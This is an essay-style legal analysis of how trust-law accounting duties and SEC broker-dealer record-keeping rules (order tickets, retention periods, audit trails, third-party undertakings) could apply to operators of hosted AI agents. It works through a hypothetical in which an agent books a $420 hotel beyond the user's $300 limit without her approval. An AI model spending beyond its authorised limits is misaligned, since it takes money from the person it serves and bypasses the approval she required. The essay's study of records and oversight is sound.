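Lord Hardwicke, an English judge, distinguished two ways of challenging an account in *Pit v Cholmondeley* (1754). To "falsify" an entry is to show that it wrongly credits the trustee for a payment; the term does not imply forgery. To "surcharge" the account is to show that it omits something the trustee should answer for. American lawyers also use "surcharge" more loosely, for any damages a trustee must pay for a breach.

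Suppose the court disallows the $420 because the operator cannot show that Dana approved it. Suppose also that the operator never claimed a $60 refund that the $180 hotel owed for a night the agent had cancelled in time.

| | Operator's own account | $420 falsified | $420 falsified and $60 surcharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts charged to the operator | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,060 |
| Payments allowed | $700 | $280 | $280 |
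| Amount that should be on hand | $300 | $720 | $780 |
| Amount actually on hand | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Amount the operator must make good | $0 | $420 | $480 |

Dana would also get back the $300 balance, for a total of $780. The $60 refund has to come from a booking other than the disputed $420 hotel. Disallowing that booking already restores its full price, so Dana would be claiming the $60 twice if the hotel owed it.

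The two challenges need different evidence. To keep its credit for the $420, the operator must justify the payment. To add the $60, Dana must first point to money that should have come in, perhaps from the hotel's cancellation terms. Delay can make a challenge harder. Under Lord Hardwicke's case, once the parties have settled an account between them, whoever wants to reopen an entry must prove it wrong.

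Dana cannot keep the benefit of the room and also recover its full price. According to the comment on § 1002 of the Code, beneficiaries may either affirm a transaction made in breach of trust or hold the trustee liable for the amount that fully compensates them. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of loss in *AIB Group v Mark Redler* (2014). A bank had lent £3.3 million on condition that its solicitors pay off an earlier mortgage, but they left about £309,000 of that mortgage unpaid. After the borrowers defaulted, the bank argued that the solicitors had no authority to release any of the money, and claimed about £2.5 million. The court awarded roughly £274,000, the loss caused by the mistake. If Dana's family slept in the $420 room, a court using this reasoning might award only the difference between that price and the price of a room Dana would have accepted.

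Dana's silence is less likely to count as ratification under trust law than under agency law. Both require knowledge of the material facts, but the comment on § 1009 also calls for an affirmative act. Failing to object is not enough, although the one-year time limit may be running in the meantime.

The account would also have to include money that was never part of Dana's $1,000. Under § 1003, a trustee is accountable for any profit it makes from administering the trust, even without a breach, and the comment gives a commission from a third party as a typical example. If the hotel paid the operator for sending it a guest, Dana could claim that payment, but she would be unlikely to learn of it unless the operator told her.

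### When an outside firm keeps the books

Section 810(c) requires the trust's interest to appear, where feasible, in the records of someone other than the trustee or a beneficiary, such as a bank or broker. According to the comment, the trustee's own internal records are insufficient, even if the trustee has told the beneficiaries what it holds, because the risk of mistake or misappropriation is serious. A balance that appeared only on the operator's dashboard would therefore not meet the requirement. A bank's records, for example, would have to show that the money belonged to a trust. Such records prove who owns the money, but not why the trustee spent it.

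A trustee can also hire someone else to keep the records. The Illinois General Assembly's *Recordkeeping and identification of trust property* requires a trustee to maintain records or have someone else maintain them, so the trustee remains responsible wherever the files are. More generally, § 807 of the Code lets a trustee delegate whatever a prudent trustee with comparable skills would delegate. The comment to that section suggests that a family trustee might prudently delegate administrative and reporting work that a trust company should be able to do itself.

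The trustee must use reasonable care in choosing the outside agent, setting the terms of the delegation and periodically reviewing what the agent does. A trustee who has done this is not liable for the agent's actions. The agent owes the trust a duty to use reasonable care to comply with the terms of the delegation, and submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts by accepting the work.

Section 807 could apply to AI agents directly, without any analogy. Suppose Dana is the trustee of a small travel fund for a niece and uses a hosted agent to book the niece's flights. The outside agent would most likely be the operator, since the software is not a person. Dana would have to review the bookings from time to time, and would need the action log and sometimes the trace. But § 807 does not list any records that the outside agent must keep. The outside agent's duty is to follow the terms,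 so Dana would have to make sure they included access to the logs before the first booking. A trustee who signed up for a service without that access would have trouble showing reasonable care in setting the terms or reviewing the work.

### When one party decides and another holds the money

With a hosted agent, the operator's software often chooses what to buy, while a bank or payment company holds and moves the money. A trustee traditionally did both jobs. This arrangement resembles a directed trust, in which the trust's terms give a "trust director" power over investments, distributions or other matters, and a "directed trustee" holds the property and carries out the director's decisions.

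Section 10 of the *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2017) requires the trustee to give the director information that is reasonably related both to the trustee's powers or duties and to the director's. The director must do the same for the trustee. Each can rely on the information the other provides, unless doing so would be willful misconduct.

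If the operator were Dana's trust director and a payment company were the directed trustee, the company would have to tell the operator that a charge had failed or that a hotel had sent money back. It is less clear whether the operator would have to tell the company about Dana's $300 limit. The limit plainly relates to the operator's duties. If the company's contract required it to block charges above a set amount, the limit would also relate to the company's duties, and § 10 would cover it. If the company only had to pay whatever the operator told it to pay, the operator could argue that the limit did not relate to the company's duties.

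Section 10 creates duties between the two firms. It gives Dana no right to the information they exchange and sets no format or retention period for it. Dana's right to information would come from the ordinary trust rules, which bind the trustee. They also bind the director, because § 8 gives the director the same duties as a trustee in a like position. But under § 11, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, neither firm has to monitor the other or tell the beneficiary that it would have acted differently. A payment company that noticed something odd about the $420 could therefore pay it without mentioning the problem.

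The directed trustee also has little responsibility for the payment. Section 9 requires the trustee to take reasonable action to comply with the director, and makes it liable only if complying would be willful misconduct. The official comments, which the Maine Legislature printed in a bill based on the Act, give the example of a direction to buy a security. The trustee must buy it within a reasonable time and at reasonable cost, but need not consider whether the purchase is wise.

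Several states, including Alaska and Nevada, had gone further and freed the directed trustee from any duty over such directions. The drafters rejected that model because a trustee traditionally has to be accountable to the beneficiary in some way. But states often modify uniform acts to attract trust business, according to *Directed Trusts*, a note by the trust company Greenleaf Trust that gives this Act as an example.

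Under the comments, a trustee who needs a director's permission before acting has a duty to obtain it, which is close to Dana's $300 rule. The Act would not treat Dana as a director, because § 5 excludes a settlor's power over a revocable trust and a beneficiary's power over the beneficiary's own interest, but the same reasoning fits. If the operator had to obtain Dana's permission, it is the natural party to keep evidence that it did, since Dana could not reasonably be expected to keep proof that the operator never asked.

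### Is an operator enough like a trustee?

Most operators, however, are not trustees and have never offered to be. A trustee accepts an office, takes title to property and is usually paid to put the beneficiary's interests first. An operator may hold only a saved card number and a set of logs. Even an operator that takes Dana's $1,000 in advance may simply owe Dana that sum, as a shop owes the holder of a gift card, unless the parties intended the operator to keep the money separate for Dana's benefit. A debt like this does not create a trust, so Dana would be an ordinary creditor if the operator went bankrupt.

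Directed trusts weaken the part of this objection that depends on title. A trust director need not own any of the trust property, but the Act still imposes a trustee's duties on the director because the director can decide what happens to that property. An operator whose software can charge Dana's card has a comparable power. But a director gets that power from the terms of a trust and accepts the role, so a court could not use the Act to impose those duties on an operator that had merely stored a customer's card.

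The difference in loyalty is harder to dismiss. Many trust rules are based on the assumption that the trustee has no interest of its own in the transaction, whereas an operator may earn commissions from the hotels it books or have reasons to favour certain sellers. Such an operator arguably needs stricter accounting than a trustee does, but a legislature would have to require it. A judge who treated the operator as a trustee to impose stricter accounting would be inventing new law.

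Dana also had more control than the beneficiaries whom trust law protects most, such as a child with an education fund who did not choose the trustee and cannot dismiss one. Dana chose the operator, set the limit and could have stopped the task. The Code reflects this difference by letting the settlor of a revocable trust give up reports altogether. The difference matters less when a hosted agent finishes the job while its user is asleep, because the power to stop a purchase is of little use to someone who learns of it afterwards.

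The cost of keeping records is a weaker objection for an operator than for a family trustee. A family trustee has to write up every payment by hand, while an operator's software can log each one as it happens. The operator's main expense would be storing sensitive records safely and letting the right people see them. A formal court accounting over a $1,000 trip would still be absurd, and § 805 of the Code allows a trustee to incur only reasonable costs. Legal fees would also deter anyone from suing over $420. Under § 1004, a court may order one side to pay the other's fees, but it doesn't have to, and few lawyers would take Dana's case on that chance.

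The case for borrowing the trustee's duties is therefore strongest when the operator holds the customer's money and chooses how to spend it. That operator could reasonably be required to justify each payment from its own records and lose the credit for any it can't justify. If the operator holds only a card number, the same rule would still make sense for the purchases it makes, but it would have no balance to report. An agent that only compares prices spends nothing, so falsifying and surcharging would not apply.

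The people who benefit most from these records may be those who never instructed the agent. For example, a son might use a hosted agent to pay for his mother's care out of her savings. If he is her trustee, he already has to account to her for every payment, and he will need the operator's records to do it.

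## What must a broker-dealer record, preserve and send to customers?

Trust law requires only "adequate" records, so that son could not know from it exactly which ones to expect. US securities law gives a detailed list for broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers (as brokers) or for themselves (as dealers).

A broker is closer to the operator of an AI agent than a family trustee is, because it acts quickly and for many people at once. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates these firms at the federal level. According to the SEC's *Federal Register 30-Day Notice* (2026), about 3,292 of them process some 36.2 billion customer order tickets a year. At that volume, nobody can rely on an employee's memory to settle a dispute.

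A broker also keeps its records for a different audience. A trustee reports to the beneficiaries, while a broker has to satisfy regulators as well, who can inspect its files without waiting for a customer to complain. An official interpretation in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-3 and Related Interpretations* (2026) gives the purpose of the record-making rule as ensuring that the SEC has the basic information it needs to police the markets. (FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the industry body that examines most broker-dealers.)

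### Records the firm must make

Rule 17a-3 lists the records a firm must create, and Rule 17a-4 specifies which records it must preserve and for how long. A firm that never wrote an order ticket has broken Rule 17a-3, even if it preserves every other record.

Some of the required records are ordinary bookkeeping. A "blotter" lists each day's trades and all cash received and paid out, and a ledger shows every debit and credit in each customer's account. The firm should update both by the next business day. For Dana's trip, these records would show the three bookings and the $10 fee, much like the trustee's account.

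The order ticket is more useful in the dispute over the $420. A firm must make one for every brokerage order or other instruction to buy or sell a security, even if the trade never happens. The ticket shows the terms of the order, any change or cancellation, the account, the price, who was responsible for the account, and who entered or accepted the order. If the customer entered the order electronically, the ticket notes that instead. It must also show when the firm received the order, when it sent it for execution and, where feasible, when the trade took place. The firm should prepare the ticket at the time of the transaction.

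Those times could settle part of Dana's case. A ticket for the $420 booking would show when Dana's approval arrived and when the agent sent the booking to the hotel. If the agent sent the booking at 2:02 and Dana approved it at 2:10, the agent acted before it had her approval.

A firm must also mark an order as discretionary if it chose the trade under authority from the customer. Dana gave the agent discretion only over bookings up to $300, so the operator would mark the $180 and $90 bookings as discretionary. If it also marked the $420 booking, the ticket would show that the agent had exceeded its authority, and if it didn't, there should be an instruction from Dana with a time of receipt. Either way, the operator would have recorded its version of events before anyone complained.

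According to an SEC notice in the Federal Register (2026), Rule 15c1-7 treats a firm's trade in a discretionary account as a fraudulent, manipulative or deceptive practice unless the firm immediately records the customer's name, the security, the amount, the price, and the date and time. Under trust law, by contrast, a missing record doesn't make an otherwise proper payment fraudulent.

The SEC estimates that about 325 firms make a total of 400,000 discretionary trades a year, or roughly one for every 90,000 order tickets. Most of an AI agent's purchases would probably be discretionary, because people use agents to avoid making each choice themselves. Those purchases would need the discretionary mark that brokers rarely use, except where the principal had given a specific instruction.

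The rule also assumes that a human exercises the discretion. A firm needs the dated signature of the customer who grants the authority and of each natural person who receives it. Software can't sign, so an operator copying this rule would have to name an employee who takes responsibility for the agent's choices. FINRA's *Notice to Members 01-80* explains that the SEC also required order tickets to identify the people involved so that regulators could more efficiently find out whether particular individuals were breaking sales rules.

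An order ticket shows that the firm used its discretion, but it doesn't have to show why the firm chose that trade. This is a large gap if the ticket is a model for AI agent records, because an investigator would still need the trace to find out why the agent chose the $420 room.

### How long the firm must preserve them

FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025) sets out two main retention periods. Broker-dealers must keep blotters and customer ledgers for at least six years, and order tickets and copies of trade confirmations for at least three. They must keep all of these records in an "easily accessible place" for the first two years. A branch office can hold its own records if it agrees to send them to the main office within 36 hours of a regulator's request.

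Rule 17a-4 also covers documents that a firm receives or produces in the course of business, whether or not Rule 17a-3 required the firm to make them. Three categories of these documents closely match the records that a hosted agent leaves.

| Broker-dealer's record | Provision | Minimum period | Nearest record of Dana's trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blotter and customer ledger | 17a-4(a) | Six years | The $1,000 received, the three bookings and the fee |
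| Order ticket | 17a-4(b)(1) | Three years | The action log's entry for each booking |
| Business communications | 17a-4(b)(4) | Three years | Dana's instruction, any request for approval and Dana's reply |
| Evidence of discretionary authority | 17a-4(b)(6) | Three years | The $1,000 budget and the $300 limit |
| Written agreements | 17a-4(b)(7) | Three years | The operator's terms of service |
| Terms for opening and maintaining the account | 17a-4(c) | Six years after the account closes | The account's standing permissions |

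The evidence of discretionary authority includes powers of attorney, anything else that shows the customer granted discretion, and company resolutions that empower an agent to act for a corporation. The resolutions would matter if a business rather than Dana had set the limit. An operator following this provision would have to preserve the $300 limit itself, not just a log entry stating that the agent had "checked permissions."

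The provision on written agreements covers every agreement relating to the firm's business, including those about a customer's account. Operators often revise their terms online, so they would need to keep the version that applied when the agent booked the room.

The communications provision is the broadest of the three. A firm must preserve the originals of all messages it receives and copies of all messages it sends, including internal ones, if they relate to its "business as such". The rule does not define the phrase, except to say that it includes dealings in security-based swaps, a type of derivative. In ordinary terms, an email about a customer's order relates to the firm's business as such, and one about an employee's lunch does not. The test is what the message concerns, so a firm can't avoid it by using a different app. (Whether a prompt to an AI model is a communication of this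 kind is a separate question.)

SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, has asked the SEC to narrow the provision. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, SIFMA argues that its original purpose was to retain written, formal and substantive messages to and from clients. That is hard to accept in full, because the rule expressly includes "inter-office memoranda and communications", which clients never see. In a case like Dana's, those could include one employee's warning to another that the agent was ignoring spending limits.

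After three years, a firm may discard the order ticket and the customer's messages, but it must still keep the ledger entry for the payment. In Dana's case, the operator could then prove that it spent $420 but might have no record of whether Dana agreed. Anyone adapting these rules for AI agents should probably require operators to keep the authorisation record at least as long as the payment record.

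Even three years is far longer than the 30 days for which OpenAI keeps its enterprise compliance logs. Under Rule 17a-4(g), a broker-dealer that leaves the business must still preserve its existing records for the rest of the required period. A similar rule would be valuable in a market with many start-ups, although someone would still have to pay for the storage after the company stopped earning money.

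Firms must keep for 18 months the reports they use to review customer accounts for unusual activity, or be able to produce them promptly on request. If a firm has changed its computer system and regenerates an old report in the new one, it must attach a record explaining each change that affected the report. An operator that replaced its agent's model would have a similar problem, because the new model might behave differently in response to Dana's original request. With a record of the change, an investigator would at least know that a rerun might not reproduce what happened.

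### Protecting records from alteration

In 1997, when firms mostly used optical disks, the SEC wrote its first detailed rules for electronic storage. They required a format that nobody could overwrite or erase, which the industry calls WORM, for "write once, read many". The SEC later accepted other technology, and from 2019 this included software that blocks changes until the retention period ends.

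Firms complained that they ran WORM systems only to satisfy the rule. Their working systems changed with every trade, so they copied records into a second system that was harder to search. When it amended the rule, the SEC (2022) acknowledged that its own staff usually took records from the working systems and asked for the WORM copy only if they suspected that someone had altered a record.

Since the amendments, a firm can choose between WORM and an audit trail. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, lists what the trail must contain:

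- every modification or deletion of the record or any part of it
- the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted the record
- the identity of the individual who did so, if applicable
- any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original

Suppose that the agent never asked Dana about the $420, and that the operator's action log originally said so. After Dana complains, an employee edits the entry, and an automatic program later deletes it. The audit trail might look like this:

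| Date and time | Who or what acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June, 14:02:11 | Booking program | Created entry: "hotel, $420, completed; approval requested: no" |
| 20 June, 09:47:30 | Employee 5517 | Changed "approval requested" from "no" to "yes" |
| 2 July, 03:00:00 | Clean-up program | Deleted entry |

Without the trail, anyone who looked at the log on 21 June would have seen only "yes". The trail must let the operator recreate the 3 June entry even after the deletion. The employee may have had an honest reason for the edit, such as correcting a software error, and the trail allows for that by keeping both the original and corrected versions. In a WORM system, nobody could have changed the first entry, so the operator would have had to save any correction separately.

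The employee's number is sufficient identification, because the SEC accepts a unique identifier in place of a name. The SEC included the words "if applicable" because a commenter pointed out that an automated process, not a person, often makes the change. The trail must still record when an automated process acted. The rule doesn't expressly require the trail to identify the program responsible, though a firm may need that information to show that the record is authentic. Because AI agents could create and edit most of their own logs, a rule for them should explicitly require the program and its version.

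Several trade groups wanted a looser standard, like the futures regulator's, under which firms would maintain "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because that standard describes how a firm should design its system but sets no testable result. An examiner can test an audit trail by asking the firm to produce the original version of an altered record. The same test would work on an operator's log without requiring the examiner to understand the AI model.

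The protection applies only to the final records that the rules require, not to drafts. A firm whose blotter updates all day needs an audit trail only for the finished daily record, so an operator copying the standard could leave out the agent's abandoned plans and intermediate steps. An audit trail also can't show that the first entry was true. If the booking program had wrongly recorded "yes" on 3 June, the system would have preserved the error.

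The storage system must also verify automatically that it has stored records completely and accurately, and it must have a backup or other redundancy. It must let the firm download each record with its audit trail, both in a human-readable form and in a reasonably usable electronic format. A firm may store its records on another company's servers but remains responsible for them.

### What the customer receives

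Customers receive a small part of this material without asking. Rule 10b-10 (*Confirmation of transactions*, Code of Federal Regulations) requires the firm to give the customer a written confirmation of each trade at or before completion of the transaction. The confirmation lists the date and time, the security, the price, the number of shares and the firm's commission, and discloses whether the firm acted as the customer's agent or traded for its own account. The SEC describes it as an invoice that also helps customers catch errors, spot conflicts of interest and detect fraud.

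Dana would have learned of the problem promptly from a confirmation of the $420 booking, perhaps while the hotel still allowed free cancellation. The confirmation would also have disclosed the operator's charges, which the beneficiary of a trust might not see until the annual report. But a confirmation doesn't have to show whether the firm used its discretion or whether the customer approved the trade.

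The SEC estimates that a confirmation costs a broker an average of 85 cents on paper and 40 cents electronically. At the electronic rate, confirming Dana's three bookings would cost about $1.20, compared with the $10 fee. Paper confirmations may soon be less common, because the SEC proposed in July 2026 to make electronic delivery the default for required disclosures, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes New E-Delivery Framework* (2026). *SEC Proposes Regulation E-Delivery*, from the law firm Katten, lists trade confirmations among the documents covered.

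FINRA's *2231. Customer Account Statements* also requires a firm to send customers a statement at least every quarter if their account had any activity, money or securities during the period. In the statement, the firm gives the opening and closing balances, asks the customer to report any inaccuracy promptly, and advises the customer to confirm any spoken communication in writing. Firms that neither carry customer accounts nor hold customers' money or securities are exempt. By the same logic, an operator would owe a statement if it held Dana's $1,000, but not if it only charged Dana's card.

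A customer can instruct the firm in writing to send account statements to someone else, but the firm must keep sending them to the customer too. It can stop only if a court has appointed someone, such as a guardian or trustee, to act for the customer, and that person gives written instructions and proof of the appointment. If the mother whose son pays for her care held the account herself and he only helped her run it, she would still receive statements showing what he and his software had spent.

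Rule 17a-3 also requires the firm to give customers a copy of every written agreement about their account. If the firm has to judge which investments suit the customer, it must also send a copy of the account record, including the customer's investment objectives, and ask the customer to mark any corrections. It must do this within 30 days of opening the account and at least every 36 months afterwards. If the operator mistakenly recorded Dana's limit as $3,000, sending Dana a similar summary before booking anything could have revealed the mistake.

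Regulators can obtain far more of a firm's records than customers can. Under Rule 17a-4(j), a firm must promptly give the SEC any record the rule requires it to preserve, along with any other record the SEC has statutory power to examine. The firm must be ready to provide electronically stored records immediately. An SEC examiner could therefore read the order ticket, the employees' messages about it and the audit trail of any changes. Neither Rule 17a-3 nor Rule 17a-4 gives the customer a right to see any of those.

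If Dana's operator had been a broker-dealer, Dana would have received a confirmation of the $420 and a statement showing it, but not the ticket that could prove whether anyone had asked for approval. Dana could complain in writing. The firm must tell customers where to send complaints, and it must record the subject and outcome of any complaint about a particular employee. An examiner who noticed the complaint could then ask for the ticket, but neither rule would require the examiner to show it to Dana.

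## Who answers for records that an outside company holds?

Long before cloud storage existed, some broker-dealers used service bureaus, outside companies that prepared and kept their books. In 1974 the SEC told broker-dealers that a firm using a bureau was as responsible for its books as if it kept them itself, and that it had to satisfy itself that the bureau would follow the SEC's rules.

That settled who was responsible, but it didn't ensure that anyone could get the records. The SEC found that when a firm or its service provider was in financial difficulty, the firm and the SEC could not always obtain the firm's books. The provider might, for example, refuse to surrender them because the firm owed it fees. Examiners most need to see a firm's books when it is failing, because customers' money may be missing. In 1977 the SEC therefore added paragraph (i) to Rule 17a-4, which requires a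 signed promise from the outside company itself.

Something similar could happen to Dana if the operator is a start-up that rents its servers and stops paying for them. The cloud company holding the log of the $420 booking would then have an unpaid bill to deal with and no contract with Dana.

### What the outside company promises

The promise is called an undertaking. Any outside company that prepares or maintains a broker-dealer's required records, on paper or electronically, must file one with the SEC. The current text is in *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

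The company states that the records belong to the broker-dealer and promises to surrender them promptly when the broker-dealer asks. The promise is needed because ownership alone would not have solved the problem of 1977. A garage, for example, can often keep a customer's car until the customer pays for the repair.

In the rest of the undertaking, the company agrees to let the SEC's representatives examine the records at any time during business hours, and to give them "true, correct, complete and current" hard copies of whatever they request. The SEC can therefore request the records directly from the outside company if the firm won't cooperate or has collapsed. Since 2022 the firm's examining authority, usually FINRA, has had the same access.

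Paragraph (i) ends by restating the principle of 1974, that the broker-dealer remains responsible.

### When the host deletes the records

Some storage contracts conflicted with these promises. FINRA's staff noticed terms that let the storage company delete or discard a broker-dealer's records, typically when the firm had not paid. The SEC's staff responded in a letter of 12 April 2018, which FINRA summarised in Regulatory Notice 18-31, *SEC Staff Issues Guidance on Third-Party Recordkeeping Services*. The SEC's staff said such terms are inconsistent with both the duty to preserve records and the undertaking. If the storage company deletes records too early, the broker-dealer commits the primary violation, and the storage company may be liable for causing it or for aiding and abetting it. FINRA advised its members to check their contracts.

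A firm can reasonably be held responsible for a deletion by its storage company, though this may seem harsh, because it chose that company and signed the contract. If it could pass on the blame, it would have less reason to choose carefully. The storage company loses its strongest means of getting paid. It can still sue for its fees or ask for a deposit, but it may have to store a bankrupt customer's files in the meantime.

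The letter gave only the staff's view. In 2022 the Commission itself took the same position and also objected to terms that let a storage company withhold records for non-payment. Neither the staff nor the Commission said such a term was void between the two companies, but a broker-dealer that agrees to one risks breaking the rule.

### The alternative for cloud companies

Cloud companies objected that they could not honestly sign the 1977 undertaking. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told the SEC that its customers keep control of their content and decide who can see it. SIFMA pointed out that only the broker-dealer can open many of the files, because it has encrypted them. The host can't print copies of those files for an examiner because it can't read them. The Committee of Annuity Insurers said that some providers refused to accept the liability.

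The SEC accepted that cloud storage works differently, but noted that a cloud company can still block its customer's access because it runs the servers. The 2022 amendments therefore allow a second, lighter undertaking for electronic records if the broker-dealer has "independent access" to them, meaning that it can regularly reach the records, and show or copy them for the SEC, without any intervention by the host. According to the SEC's guide for small firms, a firm does not have independent access if it must ask the host to transfer copies or decrypt the files. The broker-dealer, not the host, is responsible for ensuring that its access qualifies.

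| | Traditional undertaking | Alternative undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Records covered | Paper or electronic | Electronic only, with independent access for the firm |
| Who owns the records | The broker-dealer | The broker-dealer |
| Promise to the broker-dealer | Prompt surrender on request | None beyond acknowledging ownership |
| Promise to the SEC | Examination and prompt hard copies | Help "within its ability", and no obstruction |
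| Promise if the firm fails | No separate clause | The same help for a trustee who liquidates the firm |

By signing, the cloud company promises to give the SEC or the trustee only the technical support it would normally give the customer. It doesn't have to produce copies of the records. It also acknowledges that the broker-dealer has told it about the SEC's record-keeping rules, so it can't later claim that it thought the files were ordinary data.

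A firm with independent access to its records can collect them itself, so it has little need for the host's promise to surrender them. But if the host locked it out, the firm would have to rely on its contract and its ownership of the records, or hope that the SEC stepped in.

### Who can retrieve a record if the firm does not?

Even a broker-dealer that stores all its electronic records on its own machines needs another undertaking, in which someone promises regulators to download a record, with any audit trail, if the firm fails to do so. Before 2022 the firm had to hire an outsider with access to its system for this purpose. It can now use either an unaffiliated "designated third party" or a "designated executive officer" from its senior management.

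The SEC had first proposed to drop the outsider. NCC Group, which commented on the proposal, objected that firms have a reason to cooperate from the start when there is an independent way to get the records. Another commenter, 17a-4, LLC, said its regular meetings with clients brought their compliance and technology staff together. Although that company had a business interest in keeping the outsider, the SEC kept it as an option. Firms that worry about cybersecurity may prefer the officer, since an outsider with access to every record is one more target for hackers.

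SIFMA complained that the proposal seemed to require a senior officer to hold every password. Under the final rule, the officer may appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists in writing but remains responsible for the result. The SEC still expects the officer to have information about every place where the firm keeps required records, though a document listing those places is enough.

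An officer is probably the quicker choice if a firm is just disorganised, but an outsider is more useful if the firm is hiding something, because the officer works for the people hiding it.

### SIFMA's case for abolishing the host's undertaking

In its *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025), SIFMA asks the SEC to remove paragraph (i), arguing that the undertaking has become a major hurdle for firms that want to use cloud services. Cloud companies design their systems so that they have no independent access to customers' files, which SIFMA considers safer than other off-site storage. Because some of these companies refuse to sign the undertaking, a broker-dealer must either give up the service or use it without fully complying with the rule. SIFMA adds that the SEC has "rarely—if ever" used an undertaking to get a firm's documents from its host, and that the agency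 has enough tools and penalties to compel the firm or its senior leaders to produce them.

The refusals are a real problem because the broker-dealer breaches the rule if the host doesn't sign, and only the host can sign. But SIFMA's argument about access applies much better to the traditional undertaking than to the alternative, which SIFMA doesn't mention when making the argument. A cloud company can sign the alternative even if it can't read any of the files. If it still refuses, the reason is probably liability or inconvenience.

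SIFMA also claims that the SEC has not imposed these requirements on any other type of regulated entity. That is true of investment advisers, its main example, but the SEC's 2022 amendments include similar undertakings for companies that hold the records of security-based swap dealers.

SIFMA's remaining argument is that the SEC can pressure the firm instead. Pressure works on a solvent firm that can reach its own files, but the SEC wrote paragraph (i) for firms that couldn't. Fining a bankrupt broker-dealer won't give the SEC access to records on its host's servers. Once the SEC opens a formal investigation, it can also subpoena the host, which supports SIFMA's case, but a subpoena can't recover files the host has already deleted. The rare use of undertakings doesn't prove much either, because an undertaking may deter hosts from withholding records. The cost-benefit analysis and historical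 review that SIFMA requests would be useful because neither side has offered figures on how often hosts have blocked access. As of mid-July 2026, both undertakings were still in the rule.

It would be better to keep the alternative undertaking but change who bears the consequences when a host refuses to sign it. If the SEC could require hosts to sign, or treat any company that knowingly stores a broker-dealer's required records as bound by the undertaking, the broker-dealer would no longer be caught between a regulator that requires a signature and a host that won't give one.

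### Could the operator make the same promises to Dana?

If the undertaking were adapted to hosted agents, the operator would state that the authorisation record and action log for the trip belong to Dana. It would also promise to hand them over promptly on request and to keep them available for the required period. The operator could not use its terms of service to withhold or delete them, even if Dana still owed the $10 fee, and Dana could not waive these protections.

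The independent access test would be useful for judging products. A product would pass if Dana could open and download the action log at any time without asking anyone at the operator to send or decrypt it. An activity page with a download button could pass, as long as the download contained the log and not just a summary. A support address would fail because Dana would have to ask the operator for the log.

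Operators could not easily use the cloud companies' excuse. A storage company may hold encrypted files that it never reads, but in an ordinary hosted product the operator's software has to read Dana's instruction to act on it, and then it writes the log. The operator is therefore closer to the service bureau of 1977, and the traditional undertaking, with its promise to surrender records promptly, suits it better.

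The securities model depends on a regulated firm, and Dana isn't one. If Dana took the broker-dealer's place, a deletion by the operator would make Dana the primary violator and the operator, at most, an accomplice. A broker-dealer can bear that responsibility because it has compliance staff and a business to lose, and it can choose among hosts. A rule for consumers would have to make the operator primarily liable rather than the consumer.

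Dana also has no examiner. Most of what a host promises in either undertaking is for the SEC, and in the alternative undertaking every promise of help is for the SEC or a liquidation trustee. If the operator ignored Dana's request, the undertaking would not entitle any official to ask for the log. Dana could try to enforce the ownership clause in court, but that would again cost far more than $420. An adapted undertaking would need a public body to receive it and act on complaints, or a cheap way for customers to enforce it themselves.

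Dana also can't negotiate with the operator, and can only accept its terms or go elsewhere, perhaps to another operator with similar terms. Even some broker-dealers, which have lawyers and a legal duty to obtain the undertaking, can't persuade a cloud company to sign it. A rule that relied on customers to demand such a promise would protect very few of them, so the duty would have to bind operators directly, whatever their contracts say.

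### An operator writes the records it holds

A further problem is that the operator writes the log. Paragraph (i) covers outside companies that prepare records, but a promise to surrender records does not make them accurate. The words "true, correct, complete and current" describe the copies that the host gives the SEC, not the original entries.

For broker-dealers, Rule 17a-3 fills much of this gap by listing what the books must contain. The firm can also compare a bureau's entries with its own orders, and a bureau usually gains nothing by posting a trade to the wrong account. The operator, by contrast, could owe Dana $420 if its log shows that the agent never asked for approval. Even if Dana owned the log and received it within the hour, it might have no field for approvals. The undertaking would therefore have to come with a list of required contents and protection against later changes.

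Some of these difficulties disappear if the operator, rather than Dana, takes the broker-dealer's place. The operator would then answer for the records wherever they were, so it could not excuse a missing log by blaming a supplier. Its cloud company and any separate model developer would sign undertakings as the outside companies. If the operator stopped paying for its servers, the cloud company could not delete the logs over the unpaid bill, even if their contract allowed it, because it would already have promised not to obstruct access to them.

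Dana would still depend on whoever was winding up the start-up to find and send the log. The alternative undertaking gives a trustee access to the log, but the trustee may have thousands of customers to deal with and little reason to look for one family's hotel approval. For consumers, the cloud company should also have to keep the download page working for a fixed period after the operator fails. A designated third party with its own access to the logs could provide the downloads instead, but then one more company could see where Dana's family is staying.

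## What has enforcement of record-keeping rules achieved?

For more than twenty years, US regulators have fined securities firms over missing electronic records. These cases show what happens when keeping records becomes inconvenient, as it eventually will for companies that run AI agents. The standard fine for a big bank grew from $1.65 million to $125 million, and several firms paid the smaller fine and later the larger one. The SEC's current leaders consider the biggest round of cases a mistake.

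| Date | Firms | What the firms failed to do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | Five broker-dealers | Keep emails for three years, or keep them accessible for two | $8.25 million in total |
| May 2006 | Morgan Stanley | Hand over emails the SEC had asked for | $15 million |
| December 2016 | Twelve firms | Store records in an unalterable format | $14.4 million in total |
| December 2021 | JPMorgan | Keep business messages from personal devices | $125 million |
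| September 2022 | Sixteen firms | The same | More than $1.1 billion in total |
| September 2024 | Twelve firms | The same | $88 million in total, with one firm paying nothing |

### From back-up tapes to personal phones

The 2002 cases mostly involved careless record-keeping. According to the SEC (2002), some of the five firms copied email onto back-up tapes in case of a disaster and then overwrote the tapes, often within a year. Some relied on employees to save messages on their own computers, with no system to make sure they did. Nothing in the SEC's announcement suggests that the firms were hiding misconduct. An operator that deletes old logs to save on storage would be making the same mistake.

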